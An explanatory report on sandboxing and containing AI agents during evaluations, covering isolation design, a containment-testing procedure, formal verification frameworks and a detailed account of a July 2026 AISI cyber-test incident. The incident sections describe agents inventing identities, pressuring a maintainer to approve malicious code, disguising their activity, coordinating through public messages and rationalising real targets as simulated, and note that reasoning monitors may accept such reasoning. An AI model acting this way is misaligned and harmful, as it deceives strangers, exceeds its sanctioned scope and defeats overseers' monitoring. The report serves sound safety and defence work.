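Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so testers have to protect Inspect too. AISI foresaw that a sandboxed agent might one day try to attack Inspect's code, and was considering defences. Anthropic initially ran the whole agent program for its Cowork product inside a virtual machine, and nothing outside had authority to make exceptions. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent program out and kept running code inside. Anthropic says this made little difference to security because the virtual machine still restricts what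 that code can reach.

The sandbox also has to stop the agent's commands from reaching the host, the physical or virtual computer it runs on. Many sandboxes are containers. A container has its own files and programs but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory and devices. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. The AI chipmaker NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel because a flaw in a shared one can expose the host. Virtual machines take longer to start and are harder to run, so testers don't use them for everything.

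The strongest protections are outside the part of the system that the agent might take over. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for Inspect, warns testers not to rely on giving the agent a limited user account inside a container, because a capable model may obtain full administrator rights there. Two of the six main isolation measures for Anthropic's virtual machine are outside it, so they would still work if an agent gained those rights. The other four are inside, and Anthropic keeps them simple because the outer two provide most of the isolation.

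If a tester supplies no settings for a container, Inspect creates settings that turn off the container's network. Any settings the tester does supply replace Inspect's completely, and the container software normally allows outgoing internet connections. A tester who only wanted to give the agent more memory could therefore put it online by accident. Turning off the network also affects only what runs in the container, so the agent can still use a web search tool, which runs elsewhere.

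Shared folders can create another way out, because an agent that can write to the host's files could change the settings for later tests. Inspect blocks such access by default and lets testers share read-only folders. AISI notes that these checks don't cover every route, and that a container with special privileges can still give the agent access to the host.

### Matching the sandbox to the task

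AISI built its toolkit because it couldn't find a sandbox with enough security, flexibility and capacity for its tests. Some existing products could run an agent's code safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet, so testers couldn't find out what it would do with them. The toolkit has three add-ons for Inspect. The simplest manages groups of containers on one machine, another handles larger, more complicated environments, and the third provides virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's AI testing centre to adopt these add-ons.

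The toolkit comes with a protocol that distinguishes three kinds of isolation. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation prevents the model from breaking into the underlying machine. Network isolation restricts which other systems it can reach, including those on the internet. A tester can set each separately, so an agent might have powerful tools inside a strongly isolated virtual machine with no network access.

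Other researchers can use the protocol to state exactly what they assume. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandbox software, summarises its assumptions as "T0.H2.N2", which gives one level each for tooling, host and network. It explains the code as meaning a single operator, an actively hostile program inside the sandbox, and no outgoing network connections. Readers can then see that the results have little relevance to an agent with web access.

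These are choices a tester might make for different jobs:

| Test | Tools | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about computer security | None | No sandbox, because nothing runs | None |
| Repairing a program | Commands and file editing | Container | None, with the components copied in beforehand |
| Attacking a practice company | Commands and hacking software | Virtual machines | Only the practice company's machines |
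| Researching a technical problem for a week | Commands, file editing and web access | Virtual machine | Named websites, through a gateway that records the traffic |

Long research tasks that use the web are the hardest to contain, because the agent has a lot of time to find a weakness and the tester can't easily predict which websites it will need. If the tester cuts off the web, the test will measure how well the agent researches without it, which may not be what the tester wants to know.

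AISI wants senior staff and technical leads to make these decisions case by case. Its 2026 Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems behind its tests, describes the aim as "matching containment to the risk of the work". METR's *Hardening high risk evals* gives an example from METR's own testing platform, which has a standard and a strict level of isolation. Testers can choose a different level for each task in a set. They can also make exceptions to the strict level by letting the agent reach a few named sites or the whole internet. Readers of a test report therefore can't tell from the word "strict" alone what the agent could reach.

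Risk also depends on how hard the task is compared with breaking the boundary. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes that a test environment should be more secure than the target the agent has to attack. Otherwise, the agent may break the environment because that is easier than doing the task, which would create a security problem and make the score meaningless. By this rule, stronger agents need stronger sandboxes both because they are better at breaking out and because testers give them harder targets.

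### A procedure for testing the boundary

In August 2025 AISI was mainly worried that agents would damage its systems by accident. By 12 November 2026, when the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, agents had broken out of several tests. The guidance covers tests of cyber abilities when an agent can run code or use tools, passwords or networks, or when testers have weakened the model's safeguards to see everything it can do. It is mainly for senior leaders who authorise such tests.

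The directorate recommends four main actions: work out how an agent could misuse its access, limit permissions and use credentials that expire soon, test the emergency shutdown, and learn from vulnerabilities and incidents. Together with the practices from NIST and AISI's documentation, these can be turned into a procedure for testing containment:

1. Write down the boundary, and the tools, privileges and network access that the agent has inside it.
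2. State what kind of agent the boundary is meant to hold.
3. Check the boundary before the run.
4. Rehearse stopping the agent.
5. Watch the boundary from outside during the run.
6. Check it again before deleting the sandbox.
7. Record what the result doesn't cover.

For the coding agent, the boundary might be one virtual machine containing the broken program, the invented customers and a temporary password for their database. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation*, a guide for software developers, recommends describing a sandbox through testable claims instead of naming a technology. "Only the finished repair leaves, and no network traffic does" is more useful than "The agent runs in a virtual machine", which doesn't specify what can get out. A tester can check the first claim by trying to send something out and looking for anything else that has left. The guide also covers what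 happens if the isolation fails. An escape does less damage if the host holds no lasting passwords and can reach little else.

### Choosing the agent to test against

If a boundary holds during 100 ordinary repairs, it has been tested only against an agent with little reason to cross it. An agent that is stuck may try harder to cross it, and one trying to get out may search for weaknesses the whole time. The tester has to say which kind of agent the result covers. NIST recommends designing protections with the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes and flaws, which is sensible after the incidents of 2026.

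The Australian Signals Directorate also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. NIST recommends clear instructions, but those instructions aren't part of the boundary. If the coding agent stays inside the virtual machine only because someone told it to, the test hasn't shown that the machine would stop it from leaving.

To test protections against a hostile agent, NIST recommends having both people and AI systems try to break them before they are relied on, but using AI systems only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm a critical system. The test therefore needs its own containment. AISI's March 2026 benchmark, described in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox. That sandbox sits inside a second one, so an agent that escapes the first is still isolated.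 The outer layer can fail too, and *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* recommends continually monitoring and testing it. Because testers can't keep adding layers indefinitely, safety eventually depends on leaving nothing valuable within the agent's reach.

### Checking the boundary and rehearsing the shutdown

Before the run, the tester tries to cross the boundary from inside. If the network is off, an attempt to reach an outside address should fail. It could also fail because the address is wrong or the test program is broken, so the tester should first confirm that the same attempt succeeds from a machine that is online. The check takes a few minutes and would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's cyber tests before any model used it.

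Testers should rehearse the shutdown because they have at least two things to stop, Inspect and the sandbox. If they stop only Inspect, the model can't send new commands, but a program it has already started may keep running in the sandbox. If they stop only the sandbox, the model may still be able to use tools that run elsewhere, such as web search. Any password the model has copied will also keep working until someone cancels it. In the rehearsal, testers should start a harmless long-running program, stop everything, and confirm that the program has ended and any copied password no longer works.

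Testers should time the rehearsal as well. Suppose an agent finds a way to send out 5 megabytes a second, an alarm sounds after one minute, and the person on duty takes four more minutes to stop it. By then 1,500 megabytes have left. If the alarm cuts the connection automatically, the loss falls to 300 megabytes. If the gateway also limits traffic to a tenth of a megabyte a second, it falls to 6. These figures are invented, but they show why NIST recommends automated enforcement as well as drills. With a fast cut-off, however, a false alarm can ruin a test that has been running for a week.

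Records of the run should come from a place the agent can't alter. NIST recommends sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which can record outgoing traffic even if the agent has taken over everything in the sandbox. AISI added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls to its own tests after the July incident. Blocked attempts are also worth recording, because they give stronger evidence that a boundary works than a run in which the agent never tried to cross it. NIST has a separate category for near-misses, which cause no control incident but create a foreseeable risk of one.

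Afterwards, the tester compares the host's files and settings with a copy made before the run, and checks the gateway's records for unexpected traffic. Inspect normally deletes a sandbox as soon as its task ends, so the tester has to tell it beforehand to keep any needed for examination. An interrupted test can leave sandboxes behind, which testers then have to remove themselves. If the boundary failed, NIST wants operators to strengthen containment and verify it before letting the agent resume.

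### Recording what the result covers

A record for the coding agent might look like this:

| Claim | Check | What the check doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the sandbox can reach the internet | Attempts to connect before and after the run, and the gateway's records | Tools that run outside the sandbox |
| The agent can't change the host | A comparison of the host's files before and after | Anything the agent read without changing it |
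| The password stops working when the job ends | An attempt to log in afterwards | Other passwords that someone left in the code |
| Staff can stop everything within one minute | A timed rehearsal at 11 in the morning | Nights, weekends and an agent that interferes with the alarm |
| Only the finished repair leaves | A list of every file copied out | Flaws inside the repair |

The final row is where containment gives way to control, because somebody still has to read the repair.

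The record should also state which model was tested, which tools it had, how long the run lasted and whether the model's safeguards were on. These details determine what the result covers, as they would in a safety case.

The Australian Signals Directorate's November guidance doesn't cover production systems, where agents do real work, and refers organisations to the agency's May 2026 guidance instead. The division makes sense because a tester can switch off a sandbox whenever something looks wrong, but a company that cuts off a working agent may interrupt a service its customers are using. In production the coding agent also needs things the test left out, such as new components and sometimes a real database. If the company wants the test result to still apply, it can run the agent inside the same boundary, with the same virtual machine, network rules and short-lived passwords, and test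 every exception it adds.

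## The July 2026 incident in AISI's own testing

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's routine cyber tests acted against outsiders without escaping their sandbox. The test compared a new cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with an existing one. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside the range. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

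AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. To measure everything the models could do, it also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both choices were standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time.

### What the agents did

Agents began acting outside the exercise on 25 July. By 28 July they had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

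In the most serious case, that agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also tried to persuade people, or the AI tools they used, to run harmful code.

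Agents in different runs also helped each other. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and other things it had left behind. Later agents found and used these.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. The testers started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within about an hour of the alert, they had stopped all related tests, cut off internal access to the most capable models and isolated the machines.

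An hour is a fast response, but it was counted from the alarm, when agents had already been acting outside the exercise for up to three days. The alarm came from general network monitoring because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation itself.

AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) nevertheless describes the actions as having affected real people and organisations. Both descriptions can be true, since at the very least someone unconnected to the test had to deal with a deceptive campaign.

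AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and warn the users they had contacted. AISI published its account on 4 August. By then it had also scanned about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Which limits failed

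AISI was right that no agent had escaped its sandbox, but this is weak evidence that the sandbox was secure, because no agent tried to break out. Agents already had internet access, so one looking for another way to solve the challenge had little reason to attack the virtual machine. In the terms of AISI's sandboxing protocol, the incident barely tested the host isolation, and the network isolation was too loose to prevent it.

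AISI meant the agents to use the internet to fetch tools, but its systems let them do far more, and nobody had told them not to deceive people or act against outsiders. The agents broke a limit that AISI intended but had not stated, which can still count as a control incident in NIST's sense.

The task apparently came with a list of things that were out of scope. In the follow-up investigation, Mythos 5 occasionally cited the maintainer's absence from this list as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that nobody would think to put an unrelated stranger on such a list. A list of permitted targets avoids this problem because it excludes everyone the tester never thought of.

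The agents were also working on the task they had been given, and AISI attributes their actions to persistence on a hard task. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to exceed the intended scope to solve the challenge. Misconfigured prompts don't explain every case, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

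How much blame falls on the agents and how much on AISI depends partly on how the event is described. AISI called it "unsanctioned agent behaviour". Willison (2026), a programmer with a well-known blog, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". His description is harsher, but it fairly reflects who made the decisions, since AISI chose the permissions. The Record noted that this and similar incidents had raised questions about liability, which none of the technical remedies settle.

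### Why 10 in 122 is not a rate for ordinary use

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. The usual statistical range around that figure, roughly 4% to 15%, is valid only if the runs were independent samples of the same behaviour, and they were not. Neither the figure nor the range applies to agents in ordinary work.

The 8% is an average over models with very different rates. The share was 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the other five. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run and seen the same share, it would have counted about 25 such runs. The five models with a zero share had only 44 runs in total, so a true rate of more than 6% can't be ruled out for them with 95% confidence.

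The runs also influenced one another, so they too lacked the independence that a developer needs to calculate a leak rate from test results. If four of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because the agents found what an earlier one had left, then Mythos 5 agents found their own way out of the exercise in only five runs, and the same test with no shared leftovers would have given a lower figure.

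The test conditions differed from those most agents face in everyday use. The agents were attacking a simulated network with their filters off, under a prompt that wrongly suggested the task had no permitted solution. AISI says the models were not commercially available in the configuration it tested. However, an iTnews report indicates that at least one of these permissive conditions exists outside tests, because invited customers who use Mythos 5 for defensive security work get it without the classifiers built into Anthropic's generally available model.

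All this suggests that the rate in ordinary use is much lower, but the incident gives no way to calculate it.

### The changes of October 2026

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it had finished the first phase of its security work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluation activity. It had made the three changes it promised in August:

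- **Internet access.** Testers now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these tests. AISI had planned finer controls over what agents in its cyber ranges can reach. It already used such controls in all its other evaluations.
- **Monitoring.** AISI wanted its new real-time monitoring to flag or block actions outside the task's scope as they happen.
- **Test design.** AISI reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. In August it had said that designers should assume a capable model may exceed its remit and limit the possible effects in advance. It was also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

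The network controls are probably the most valuable of these because they work regardless of an agent's reasons. However, a human attacker can use the whole internet, so a test without it may underestimate what an agent could do for an attacker. AISI hopes to constrain the agents while keeping its tests realistic enough, but blocking more addresses will usually make a test less realistic.

AISI also needed a better way to notice when an old decision had become unsafe. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI had published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This was a warning because, although cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, in both cases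 the agent looks for a route that its testers didn't intend.

### The follow-up experiments

On 23 October AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. During the incident, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether this was a reasonable mistake, and whether correcting it would have stopped the attack.

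They used compaction, a feature of long tasks in which the system periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. The original summaries contained words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and things, so an agent resuming work from one would start with that mistake already in its notes.

The researchers took the record from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and reworded the summary neutrally. They added zero to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. In one set of trials, the model continued the task while a simulator supplied the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. In another, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

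After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued attacking in all 25 trials, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 trials.

Telling the model the facts didn't stop it, but telling it what not to do did in 22 of 25 trials. An explicit rule in July might therefore have prevented most of what happened, and it might have worked even better in the operator's own instructions than in a summary. But three failures in 25 are far too many for a limit protecting real people, so AISI would still have needed to enforce it.

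Five other models also frequently continued the attack after saying, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at a cyber challenge and gave the agent a chance to attack an outsider instead.

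| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
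| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mostly because an attack looked difficult. That is less reassuring than the same score from Opus 5.5, and a more capable model that reasoned the same way might attempt delivery. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because that model usually reached its text limit before its runs were due to end.

The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but it is unclear why. They were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, a suspicion Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to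 better alignment.

### What the agents believed

In August AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. The record allows at least three interpretations.

The most charitable reading is that Mythos 5, working on an invented challenge in a simulated network, mistakenly assumed that the people it found were invented too. That assumption isn't absurd, since the designers of an exercise could include a simulated person for agents to deceive.

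Its justifications make this reading harder to accept. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. In 17%, it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be simulated.

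The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", in which a model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They suspect that training may have rewarded models for reasoning this way, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to show this. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain these arguments well.

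The agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. This seems to fit the possibility that it knew its targets were real and deceived them anyway only slightly better than it fits an honest mistake, because an agent that thought it was playing an attacker in an exercise would also hide from the defenders.

The clarification experiment is better evidence because it changed what the model had been told but kept the task the same. If a false belief had been driving the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model. The correction didn't stop it, which counts strongly against a simple mistake but doesn't show that the model knowingly chose to harm someone. The model may not have had one settled belief, and may have drawn on different habits when working on a long task than when answering a question. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this possible, and suggest that alignment training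 may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks.

One weakness of the experiment is that the maintainer really was simulated, so a model that noticed this and carried on would have been right. The researchers think this affected Mythos 5 too little to undermine their main findings. It is a much bigger problem for GPT-6 Astra, which correctly stated in 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios that the results of its actions were fabricated. The researchers also had to rely on the models' reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

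AISI and Anthropic, which were both investigating the incident, shared findings and agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted records. Anthropic called the behaviour severe in its analysis, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). But neither investigation was independent, because AISI was examining a failure in its own tests and Anthropic a failure in its own model. AISI had said in August that it intended METR to carry out an independent review, and in October it was giving METR access to the records.

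### What the incident implies for AISI's threat assumptions

AISI's agenda assumes that nobody can guarantee alignment, but its cyber tests in July relied on the models being aligned. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told to avoid such behaviour. By 23 October, it had written that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which applies the Control team's assumption to AISI's own testing.

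The incident falls outside the agenda's four harms because the people at risk were strangers and the agents were working for a government institute, not inside the company that built them. AISI has since said the danger arises wherever capable agents work in "an internal research or privileged-access setting". That includes outside testers, who may run a company's most capable models with their filters off even if they don't have its training code.

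The incident also shows a risk in relying on instructed attackers in control tests. They have no need to persuade themselves that an attack is harmless, whereas Mythos 5 attacked while reasoning that its targets weren't real. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning could catch instructed attackers but accept reasoning like Mythos 5's, and a company that had tested only with instructed attackers wouldn't know. Anthropic thinks its monitor would probably have accepted Mythos 5's invalid reasoning in one of the company's own incidents.

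The excuse isn't confined to tests. OpenAI has reported that its models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. At that rate, a company running 100,000 tasks a day would see 760 cases. Most would presumably be harmless, but it would be worrying if an agent used the idea to justify something it would otherwise have refused to do.

The alarm that worked in July responded to data leaving a machine, regardless of the agent's reasoning. This is a reason to combine monitors that read reasoning with simpler checks on what agents send and change. Those checks could still miss an agent that behaved just as badly through ordinary-looking traffic, and AISI's agents had been active for up to three days before one of them triggered the alert.

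The agents' use of what others had left behind is relevant to another part of the agenda, which is to study when a ban on communication between agents would fail. AISI had put its agents in isolated virtual machines, but they could all reach the same public website, and one agent's messages there were enough to connect them. Stopping agents from communicating therefore requires checking every outside place where one can write and another can read.

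## What containment frameworks outside AISI take from the agenda

AISI published its agenda partly to get others working on the same problems. Several frameworks for containing agents have appeared since, and some closely resemble the agenda. But resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because a researcher who had never heard of AISI could also decide to plan for an agent that can't be trusted. Citations and the use of AISI's software or definitions are better evidence.

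By that standard, AISI has visibly influenced how people test agents, but there is much less evidence that the agenda itself has shaped how they design limits.

### What others have taken from AISI

AISI's tools have spread furthest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AI safety non-profits across the world have adopted them. In its Engineering Playbook, AISI invites researchers to take single components and organisations to copy the whole design. It also notes that outsiders already extend the code of Inspect, its testing software. Using the tools doesn't commit anyone to the agenda, since a tester could use Inspect to measure how well a model answers chemistry questions without checking whether it might try to escape.

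Two works already discussed also borrow ideas from AISI. *AI Code Sandboxes* states its assumptions in the notation of AISI's sandboxing protocol, and Mylius's hazard analysis starts from AISI's safety case sketch, which the agenda also uses as its example. AISI's work clearly affected how both works set up the problem, but they drew on the protocol and the sketch rather than on the agenda itself.

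Other frameworks from 2026 have weaker connections to the agenda. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) and *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) cite no work by AISI. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites AISI's finding that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from about 10% to 50% in two years. This is evidence that the paper uses AISI's capability tests, but not that it draws on AISI's control research.

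The fourth, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), has "AI Safety Institute" on its cover. This refers to Australia's institute, not the UK's, which used the same name until February 2025. Researchers at Gradient Institute wrote the report, and Australia's industry department paid for it as a follow-up to an earlier one on risk analysis.

These frameworks may have taken the premises they share with the agenda from the same source AISI did. AISI's definition of control protocols includes the phrase "intentional subversion", which is also in the title of a 2024 paper on AI control by Greenblatt, Shlegeris and others. Moon and Varshney cite that paper.

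Counting citations would also miss some influence. AISI advises developers in private, and a company that narrowed its agents' permissions after such a conversation might never say why. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with institutes like AISI, often set up with British help, and those institutes could pass on its approach without mentioning the agenda.

### A proof about the software around the model

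AISI planned to test control measures by having people and models attack them. Moon and Varshney try to prove mathematically that certain attacks can't succeed.

They prove properties of the agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions, not of the model itself. They compare this to a nuclear reactor whose control rods drop under gravity when active control is lost, so the reactor shuts down regardless of what went wrong.

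They write the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The Dafny code represents the model as a procedure with no body. The proof may assume only that this procedure returns an action of a known type, such as "read the file at this path" or "call this tool", so it must show that the framework obeys the safety rule for every action the procedure could return. Programmers call this treatment "havoc".

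This assumption is more demanding than the one in a control test, where testers may underestimate how good the agent's attacks are. A havoc proof covers every possible attack through the framework, including the best one, so testers don't have to draw out the model's full ability first.

The proof uses two descriptions of the framework, an abstract one that sets out what it may do and a detailed one of how it operates. At each step the framework is in some state *s*, receives an action *a*, produces an event *e* in the outside world, and moves to a new state *s′*. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) says whether the step is acceptable. Moon and Varshney have to establish four things:

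1. The two descriptions start in matching states.
2. Whenever the detailed version takes a step, the abstract version can respond to the same action with a matching event and end in a matching state.
3. If the abstract step obeys its policy, the matching detailed step obeys its own.
4. The abstract version obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions.

The proof works through a run one step at a time. Every run of the detailed version has a matching run of the abstract version, and abstract runs are always safe, so every step of the detailed run is safe too.

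### One rule, worked through

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. They proved that an agent using it can read files only in its own workspace, call only listed tools, and take no more than a set number of steps.

Suppose the coding agent's workspace is the folder `/repair`. Under the rule about files, when the model asks to read the file at path *p*, the framework checks whether *p* starts with `/repair`. If it does, the framework reads the file and adds *p* to a record. Otherwise it does neither.

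Let *Rₙ* be the record after *n* steps. The claim is that every path in *Rₙ* starts with `/repair`.

- At the start, *R₀* is empty, so it contains no forbidden path.
- Suppose the claim holds for *Rₙ* and the model asks for *p*. If *p* starts with `/repair`, then *Rₙ₊₁* is *Rₙ* with one more permitted path.
- If *p* starts with anything else, or the model asks for something other than a file, then *Rₙ₊₁* = *Rₙ*.

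The claim therefore holds for *Rₙ₊₁* in every case and, by induction, after any number of steps. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chose *p*, so the framework would refuse a request for `/passwords/database` even if the model repeated it a million times or chose the path after months of planning. By comparison, 300 tests of the same rule without a failure would leave open a failure rate of up to 1%.

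Dafny checked each route through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, then converted the verified code into Python. When Moon and Varshney gave the Python version a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones.

### What the proof misses

A proof can be valid even if the rule it checks doesn't match what the rule's author meant. In Moon and Varshney's published extract, the file rule checks how the path starts. But `/repair-private/passwords` and `/repair/../passwords` both start with `/repair`, even though the two dots in the second path mean "go up one folder". Unless some other part of the software resolves the path first, the framework would open both files without breaking the rule as written. A programmer who noticed this could fix it in minutes, but Dafny can't determine which folders the company wanted to protect.

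A rule can also be true without protecting anything. Moon and Varshney used Claude models to write the formal specifications, and worried that a model that had seen the framework's code would present a description of the code as a rule. They hid the code while the model wrote the rules, and ran a comparison in which the model could see it. In one comparison run, the rule required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list, but the specification never recorded any tool calls, so the rule was true and protected nothing. It still passed all three automatic checks meant to catch bad specifications. Before relying on such a proof, a company should ask for an example of an action that would break the rule.

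Containment also depends on the agent having no way to affect the world except through the framework. Moon and Varshney call this "effect exclusivity" and recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, because a flaw in the operating system or in Python could let the agent bypass it.

An agent can do harm through actions the rule allows, even if it has no other route. In OpenAI's July test, according to the company's preliminary account, which Siddik reviews, the models could reach the network only through an internal service that supplied software packages, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw in that service. Even if OpenAI had proved that its framework would connect only to the package service, the attack would not have broken that rule, because the models were allowed to contact the service they broke into.

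The same goes for a hidden flaw in the coding agent's repair. If a tool for sending email is on the approved list, the agent can also email a password to a stranger, unless another rule limits the recipients. Rules can cover details such as recipients and file paths, but Moon and Varshney accept that no rule can cover whether a message is honest.

Command-line access is a more serious limitation for AISI's purposes. Moon and Varshney concede that if a framework lets the agent run any command, the guarantee is only as strong as whatever restricts the commands. Coding and research agents usually need to run arbitrary commands, so the method suits an assistant that can only book and cancel gym classes much better than an agent working inside an AI company. Among the agenda's four harms, it could block some routes for stealing weights and secrets, but it offers little against sabotaged research.

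The evidence so far comes from two sample workflows in a framework with four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney next want to try larger frameworks, which will have many more cases to prove. They also argue that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable, which is right for the actions it covers. But a more capable model would be better at finding actions the proof doesn't cover and at doing harm with permitted ones, so the guarantee might cover a shrinking share of the risk.

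This is still useful for a safety case, because a developer could replace an estimated failure rate for one barrier with a proof and spend the testing time on the barriers that nobody can prove anything about.

### Stating the conditions of a test

Siddik reviews the environments used to test agents' hacking ability, drawing on 99 sources and two sets of incidents, the Hugging Face breach and the cyber tests in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet. The review mainly argues that the test environment is part of the security boundary. A benchmark score measures a model's performance under fixed conditions but doesn't show whether the environment would have contained the model.

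Siddik proposes a written protocol that ties a claim about containment to one stated configuration. Much of it, such as listing the agent's access and testing its routes to the outside before the run, overlaps with official guidance from Australia and the United States. Siddik also wants testers to decide in advance who can pause the test and who must notify outsiders.

Writing down the configuration might not have prevented AISI's own incident. AISI had chosen to give its agents open internet access, so it could have recorded that accurately and still gone ahead.

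The review also reports that when Hugging Face investigated the breach, the safety filters on commercial AI models blocked it from analysing the real attack commands, because the filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Containment plans can easily overlook this problem, so an organisation that expects to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand that the model will help.

Only 12 of the 99 sources had been peer reviewed, and the accounts of both sets of incidents come from organisations involved in them, so Siddik marks their factual claims as preliminary.

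### Six constraints on groups of agents

ElBendary writes about companies that use several agents together, often with one agent, the orchestrator, coordinating the others. Least privilege limits what an agent can reach. ElBendary thinks companies also need "least agency", which limits what an agent may decide and specifies who has to check the decision.

The architecture starts with a "contract" for each task, which states what must be true before and after the task. Six constraints apply:

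- An agent that carries out a task never verifies its own work. Each contract has a separate verifier.
- The company checks the contracts for contradictions before deployment, and a person approves them.
- Every action belongs to one identified run of one business process.
- Agents lose their working memory when the run ends.
- An agent can save a method to its long-term memory only after a verifier has compared it with the logs.
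- Ordinary software, not a language model, checks that everyone has followed the structural rules.

ElBendary illustrates this with job applications. One agent scores a candidate's CV, a verifier checks that the score uses only permitted information, and the agents start afresh with the next candidate. A CV might contain a hidden instruction to give the candidate top marks. That could fool the scoring agent, but an ordinary program would still reject a score that is in the wrong form or cites the candidate's age.

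It would be harder to show that age had no effect on the score. A language model's explanation can list only skills and experience even when something else affected the result. ElBendary leaves such problems to a separate layer of filters and classifiers, and says that the architecture doesn't guarantee how well that layer works. Moon and Varshney draw a similar distinction between what crosses a boundary and what the content means. The coding agent's hidden flaw is a hard case under both accounts, because detecting it depends on understanding what the code does, which the architecture can't guarantee.

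Nobody has yet tested the architecture. The CV example describes how a system would behave, and ElBendary calls the supporting propositions correctness arguments, not formal proofs. They assume, among other things, that no agent can alter the logs. The paper says prototypes and adversarial tests are still needed to find out how well the constraints work and how much overhead they add.

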